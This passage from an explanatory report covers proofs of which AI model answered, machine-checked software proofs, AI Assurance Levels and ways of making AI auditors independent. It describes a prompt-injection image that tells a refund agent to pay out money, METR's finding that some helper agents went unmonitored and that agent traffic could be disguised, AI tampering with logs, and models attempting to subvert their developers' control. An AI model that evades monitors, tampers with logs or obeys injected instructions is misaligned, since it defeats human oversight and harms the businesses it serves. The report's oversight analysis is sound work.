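| Computing time per chip, compared with normal running | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

At those rates, an assessor's 5,000 test requests of 1,024 tokens each would need about 13 hours of proving on one H100 and produce 94 gigabytes of proofs. A real refund case would need more, since the agent calls the model several times and its instructions alone may exceed 1,024 tokens. The cost would still be affordable for a test. Proving every customer reply would be much too expensive, but the shop could ask for proofs of a random few after receiving the replies. If the supplier had used a cheaper model for a tenth of the replies, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

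Zero-knowledge proofs for machine-learning models have quickly become faster to produce. Researchers were attaching them to models' test results in 2024, but the method was far too slow for the largest models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best such proofs for language models as thousands of times slower than running the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve needs about nine seconds.

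### What FlashProve can't yet do

Nobody can use FlashProve to check Claude. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress", and there are no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other laboratory, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*.

Song, an independent researcher working on a rival design, identifies a more basic problem. Commercial servers calculate with decimal fractions and round them slightly at each step, whereas FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers. The two versions can produce different replies when the text is long or when two possible next words are almost equally likely. An honest supplier then can't produce a proof for the reply it sent. If "approve" and "refuse" were almost equally likely for the refund agent, the shop might especially want a proof and be unable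 to get one. A missing proof is therefore weak evidence of cheating. The model also has to choose its words in a repeatable way, either by always taking the most likely one or by using a fixed source of randomness.

Song's own design checks a random sample of the steps in the calculation as it actually ran, allowing for rounding. In trials on five models, it wrongly rejected none of about 3.8 million pieces of honest calculation. But sampling catches only large-scale cheating. If half the work is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. The chance has to be that small because a dishonest supplier can retry in secret until it gets a sample that misses the errors. If the supplier replaces slightly less than half of the words in every reply, the default settings don't guarantee catching it. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes the proofs require about 6.6 times the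 resources.

For the refund agent, a limit of even a tenth is too loose. An attacker who controls the supplier's server might need to change only one word, from "refuse" to "approve", and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from what the design guarantees. FlashProve covers the whole reply, so it protects better against this attack despite the rounding problem. Song's method is a better fit for a customer who mainly suspects the supplier of cutting corners to save money.

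Open models allow a simpler approach because their weights don't need to be kept secret. *Sable* (2026) describes a system in which anyone can recompute the model's fingerprint from the published weights. A proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. A shop whose agent runs on an open model could use the fingerprint to confirm that the supplier is serving the published version rather than one retrained to obey a secret phrase.

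Proofs like these would also help with doubts about the assessor. According to Сизов, FlashProve's developers mention claims that a leading cybersecurity model has checked software for vulnerabilities. If an assessor charges for a week of attacks by such a model, a proof attached to each attack would show that the assessor didn't use a cheaper one. The proofs wouldn't show that the assessor gave the model sensible instructions or enough time.

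### Machine-checked proofs about software

The parts of an agent around the model are ordinary software, and a developer can sometimes prove that a property of these parts holds for every possible input. A program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs well suited to AI models, because the checker will reject any nonsense they write. For the same reason, a buyer doesn't have to trust the proof's author, even if the author is the developer.

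Such proofs used to take so much work that only a few critical systems had them. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the shared components that programmers use to build larger programs. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), an average of nearly 1.5 million per library. Nobody could read that much, so confidence in the result depends on the checker and on the statements that Claude proved.

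The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on random inputs to find crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to part of a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs that 239 of these programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover every input under 64 MB, which no amount of random testing could do.

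The proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V chip. The shop's server probably has a different type of chip, for which the same source code produces different machine instructions. The shop may also use parts of a library that the entry points never reach. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs, including some that had gone unnoticed for years, before it could complete the proof, so a shop running an older version may still have them.

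The statement being proved can also be wrong or incomplete. Anthropic used the proof language Lean to verify the security of FlashProve's design, but Pogorelec reports that the company doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the program people run all match. Somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the intended design by hand, and the program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. Anthropic's candour about these limits is useful. A buyer who hears that software is "formally verified" should ask for the exact statement in plain language and which version of the code it covers.

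### What the techniques would catch at the shop

Customers send the refund agent photographs of broken kettles. A memory error in the library that opens the photographs could let an attacker take over the server, and a proof like Claude's could rule out such errors in the code it covers. But the proof wouldn't stop an attacker from sending a valid image file of a note that tells the agent to refund 500 euros, because the library would open it correctly and pass the instruction on to the model.

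The refund cap is much better suited to proof. A developer could try to prove that the payment program refunds no more than the customer paid, and only to the original card. Such a proof would hold for every email, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, because the limit doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. It would not cover other ways the agent could give away money, such as a store-credit tool the developer adds later.

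There is no comparable proof that the model will resist prompt injection, partly because it is unclear what to prove. Nobody has a precise rule for which requests in a customer's email the agent should follow.

| What goes wrong | Test in protected hardware | Proof of which model replied | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessor invents the test results | Prevents it, if the hardware is sound | Helps if every test reply has a proof | No help |
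| The supplier switches to a cheaper model | Detects it if the live agent is attested too | Detects it | No help |
| A malformed photograph crashes the server | Detects it only if the test includes one like it | No help | Rules it out for the code and inputs covered |
| A manager raises the refund limit to 500 euros | Detects it if the hash covers the limit and the live agent is attested | No help | Detects it only if the proof fixes the limit |
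| The test emails are too easy | No help | No help | No help |
| A new prompt injection fools the model | No help | No help | Can limit the loss |

In the row about the refund limit, the hash will change when the manager raises the limit if it is stored in the agent's own files, but not if it is a setting on the payment company's website. Song also excludes the accuracy of what outside tools return. If the order database contains the wrong price, the right model can process it without error, produce a valid proof, and still refund the wrong amount.

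Easy tests are a particular danger with protected hardware, because the assessor commits to the emails in advance and keeps them secret. A signature on the results is valid even if the attacks were weak, and the shop can't tell whether they were. The assessor could publish each set of emails after it stops using them, so that anyone could check them against the old hash and judge how hard the tests were.

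Even a hard set of emails, if fixed, can't adapt to the agent as a real attacker would. The assessor could instead commit to an attacking program and let it adapt inside the protected machine. If the attackers are human, the machine could sign a log of everything they send. The log would show what they tried and for how long, and the shop could give it to another expert for an opinion.

A small developer can get part of the benefit without any of this equipment. It can ask the assessor to sign the report and include the exact model name and hashes of the agent's instructions, tool list and permission settings. When the shop later asks whether the report still applies, the developer can compute the hashes again. This won't stop a dishonest developer from supplying the old files while running new ones, but an honest one will quickly find out if the files have changed since the test.

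## AI Assurance Levels and proposals to police the auditors

Software can check a signed test result or a mathematical proof, but relying parties still need an auditor to check whether a company follows its own safety rules. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, head of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and co-authors from more than twenty organisations proposed a scale for stating how much an audit leaves to trust. They and others have also proposed ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

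### The four levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor sees more of the company and takes less on trust. The level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion | Rough cost |
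|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, tested remotely with and without its safety filters; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of tests gave no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals of key systems, samples of training logs, records of computing use, safety documents, staff interviews | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its own release rules | $1 million or more |
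| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice and chips to test to destruction | Nobody has a completely new way to cheat, and well-studied cryptography holds | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to evade them | Several million dollars a year |

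The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor can find mistakes and sloppy work but would probably miss deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think AAL-4 might eventually be needed for something like an agreement between the United States and China.

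The higher levels also protect against results that are correct but misleading. For example, an auditor at AAL-1 might find that a company's public chatbot is well controlled and never learn that its engineers use a version with far broader permissions.

### Why AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible

In January 2026, Brundage and his co-authors considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

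The first of their three reasons is that an auditor can't easily tell whether the evidence is complete. Someone could switch off a safety feature, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and leave little trace. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers and accounting for all the company's computing power, so that a secret training run would show up as a gap.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information that would convince a sceptic is often the information competitors most want to steal. Testing inside protected hardware could help, but early trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used only small systems that were not in production. Finally, a company can change its systems within minutes, so a high level of assurance requires constant monitoring.

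Later events have brought AAL-3 closer. METR now has people working inside Anthropic with no set end date, and FlashProve has greatly reduced the resources needed to prove which model wrote a reply. But FlashProve can't show what a company has trained. AAL-3 also requires that the auditor be free to examine anything, and METR lacks that authority. Anthropic could still withdraw the question of how it divides its computing power from METR's review.

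Other events have made AAL-3 look more distant, because it assumes that the monitoring works. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper from the policy research organisation GovAI, reports that when METR attacked Anthropic's monitoring in March, it found that a bug had left some helper agents unmonitored and that changing one setting could disguise where an agent's traffic came from. Anthropic fixed the bug within a day. After the falsified records at OpenAI in July, an auditor also has to consider that the AI might tamper with the logs even if the company is honest.

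No AI company appears to have announced an AAL-3 audit, so early 2027 looks too optimistic.

### Three earlier cases on the scale

METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits AAL-1 well because METR tested one model remotely and relied on OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. Readers could tell from the label that they shouldn't draw conclusions about the rest of OpenAI, but not that OpenAI had power over the published post.

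METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, is harder to assign to one level. METR spent eleven weeks on it and drew on interviews and internal records, which is close to AAL-2, but it never used the unreleased models, so its technical access was below AAL-1.

The investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face fits the scale worst. Six days is short even for AAL-1, and the investigators couldn't run the main model. Yet they checked whether OpenAI had given them nearly all the relevant transcripts, which is the kind of test for missing evidence that the higher levels require. Brundage and his co-authors designed the scale for audits of whole companies, so its poor fit with an incident investigation isn't surprising. Separate grades for access, duration and freedom to publish would give readers more information about all three cases than a single level.

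### A small company's agent

The scale doesn't suit the online shop's refund agent well. Brundage and his co-authors wrote it mainly for frontier developers, and they acknowledge that companies building on someone else's model face different problems. A one-person developer could hand over all the code, settings and logs in an afternoon, but can't provide the model's weights or training records. An expert might need only two days to establish that the payment system enforces the refund cap. That conclusion could be very reliable, but such a short audit wouldn't reach AAL-1.

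The cost is also out of proportion. Even the cheapest level, at $300,000 or more, could cost more than the agent earns.

Two of the paper's ideas would still help the shop and cost almost nothing. An assessor can list what they accepted without checking, such as the developer's statement that the test copy has the same refund limit as the live agent. They can also state in the report which changes would make it invalid. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse or drop to a lower level automatically after such changes, until someone reviews them.

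### Money, job offers and inspections

The mildest remedy for an auditor's dependence on its client is disclosure. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes public registers of auditors' financial ties and would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. Apollo Research already bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. Rules about individuals' shares don't address the audit organisation's own interest in winning the next contract. Other professions also limit the share of an audit firm's annual fees that can come from one client, often to 10 or 15 per cent. Such a limit would be hard to meet because there are so few frontier companies to audit.

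A cooling-off period makes an assessor wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed. Nuclear regulation, bank supervision and financial auditing all use such rules. Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotating assessors so that they don't grow too close to a company's staff, but note that each new team would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning. Strict rules could also exclude many of the few people who understand the technology. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting someone who recently left an AI company do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

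Even with disclosure and waiting periods, the company still chooses and pays its auditor. At AAL-3, someone else would have to pay. Insurers could do so, or a regulator could run a common pool, perhaps funded by an industry levy. Brundage and his co-authors didn't choose between these models but wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. There has been little so far. METR relies on donations instead of payment from the companies it audits, but not every assessor could do this.

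They also want governments to set up a body that inspects auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The United States created that nonprofit after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. An equivalent for AI would set standards, fine bad auditors and withdraw their accreditation. It could also give a second auditor the same evidence to check whether both auditors reach the same conclusion. An inspector could have done this in November with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

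Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, which would probably get more work if audits became common. But the proposal's stricter rules on payment and inspection would also constrain those organisations, so it doesn't only serve their interests.

### The Gujarat experiment

A two-year field experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that such reforms can work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

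Since 1996, plants that could cause heavy pollution had been required to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper: audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an inaccurate report could cost an auditor its certification. But plants and auditors told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so auditors were presumably skipping some.

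All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. The researchers randomly placed half of them in a new system with four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the readings, each of which had a 20 per cent chance of a check.
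- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate, as judged by these checks.

The other half kept the old system, in which 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent, less likely to make such a false report.

Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time, and the improvement held when the researchers compared these auditors' reports across the two groups. This suggests that the old arrangement corrupted the reports, and that differences in honesty between auditors alone don't explain the improvement. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

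The experiment's main weakness is that it tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers have some separate evidence that the accuracy pay helped, but the study doesn't prove that random assignment or a common pool would work alone. It does suggest that rotation isn't enough, because the old system already limited how long a firm could audit the same plant.

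### How far the result carries over

Gujarat's audits most closely resemble SOC 2 reports. Both markets have many similar customers, interchangeable auditors and records that a second person could check. A very low price is a warning sign in both. By its accuser's account, Delve charged $6,000 for a package that included a 200-hour penetration test, or at most $30 an hour for the test. Rechecking a random fifth of the results would make fabrication risky, because an auditor who invented ten results would have about an 89 per cent chance of having at least one checked.

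Tests that attack an agent are harder to police this way. In Gujarat, the second team measured the same pollutant in the same place. A second tester can replay a reported attack on a saved copy of the refund agent, but a clean report is harder to check. If the second tester gets a wrongful refund where the first failed, the first may have been lazy, less skilled or unlucky. Rechecks would therefore catch invented tests better than weak ones.

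Random assignment would work worst for assessors inside AI companies. Apollo Research and SecureBio have different skills, so random assignment could send a specialist in deceptive models to assess biological risks. There is also no instrument for checking a judgement such as METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Payment from a common pool would be easier to adopt because it doesn't require assessors to be interchangeable.

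Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, which gave plants a strong reason to respond to honest reports. A shop can only refuse to buy an agent. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The experiment is strong evidence that changing how auditors are paid and checked can change what they report, but weaker evidence that honest reports would make AI developers behave better.

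### Three proposals for assessors inside AI companies

Three groups published proposals for embedded assessments within about two weeks in September. The groups overlap, so their agreement means less than it would if they were independent. Four people worked on both GovAI's paper and *Frontier AI Auditing*, and two of them also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce and several other evaluation organisations founded in December 2025. It has more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Its strictest conditions concern money and retaliation. Assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess, and they need funding that will continue even if their findings embarrass it. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, announced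 on the day the Forum published the letter, appears to break the first of these conditions. The Forum also wants companies to use several assessors and encourage them to publish their disagreements.

Charnock and colleagues want assessors to be present continuously and to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They say the company should then publish what it will change, by when, and why it rejects any recommendation. This would make it much harder for a company to welcome a critical report and then ignore it. They recommend starting with how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents can access, and whether its models pursue unintended goals.

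The two proposals differ on who should hear about problems first. The AI Evaluator Forum wants assessors to be able to contact the company's board directly. Under GovAI's plan, a senior employee responsible for safety receives the findings, and serious or unresolved problems then go to the board. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a government body as a last resort. They acknowledge that the employee may have reasons to downplay a problem, so the Forum's approach seems safer for urgent cases.

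Both proposals would let companies redact only certain kinds of sensitive information. But the Forum would allow redactions of important intellectual property, and Anthropic could have given that reason for many of its redactions in November. A narrow rule therefore needs someone other than the company to settle disputes about it.

Apollo Research takes a different approach and asks assessors to verify or disprove specific claims by the developer. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four, all about whether a model tries to subvert its developer's control:

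1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. The developer would detect reasoning about subversion.

Readers of such a report can see which claim failed. But the third claim is much easier to disprove than to prove. One logged attempt refutes it, while a random sample of 3,000 transcripts in which no attempts are found would still be consistent with an attempt in one of every 1,000. At that rate, a collection as large as the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned in August would contain about 481,000 attempts. The third claim also depends on the fourth, because an assessor can't count attempts that nobody can detect.

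A list of claims can also miss problems that nobody thought to make a claim about. GovAI's continuous presence is better suited to finding those, so the two approaches would work well together.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to commission an outside audit. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers must also report their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal AI use, by default every quarter. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also focuses on written safety plans and incident reports, and does not appear to require an outside audit.

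The European Union goes further for companies that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that this requirement depends on whether they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, but makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed.

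Illinois has the clearest audit requirement. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. Such an audit resembles a controls audit more than an attack on the model, so the auditor might confirm that a company follows its framework even if the framework is weak.

None of these rules requires the refund agent's developer to let anyone attack it.

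### Cost, capacity, leaks and empty audits

Brundage and colleagues admit that small start-ups might abandon a product if they couldn't afford even a basic audit. Lawmakers can avoid this by covering only the largest developers, as Illinois does, but then the rules don't cover most agents that businesses buy. A cheaper test for small developers would probably have to focus on the agent's tools and permissions and leave testing the model to its supplier.

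Qualified assessors are also scarce. In January 2026, Brundage and his co-authors estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, including about 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Apollo has now committed six people to one OpenAI project for four months, which is roughly 30 to 40% of its staff unless it has grown. Training academic researchers could help, but poor auditors will do some of the work if a law requires more audits than good auditors can perform.

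Auditors also face legal risks. A company could sue over a report that hurts its share price, and fear of a lawsuit might lead a small assessor to refuse to assess the most dangerous systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* and GovAI propose legal protection for assessors who test in good faith and stay within agreed limits.

Companies worry about leaks, especially when an assessor also works for a competitor, as METR does. Company laptops, background checks and a ban on taking copies off-site reduce this risk. But they can also let a company control an assessor's notes or see which problems the assessor is investigating. Charnock and colleagues recognise that too much control could weaken an assessor's independence. It would help if companies kept the people who check the laptops for leaks apart from the teams under assessment.

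The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety work but can't replace it. This view suits the large developers who belong to the Forum, but it is also true, because an assessor can't make every daily decision for a company. Audits could become a formality, and managers could treat a pass as a reason to do less safety work themselves.

Before the experiment, Gujarat already required audits, but the regulator thought they were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry argued in court that the requirement should be scrapped because the regulator didn't follow up on the reports, but lost. Illinois could get similar results from its annual audits if nobody inspects the auditors or acts on what they find.
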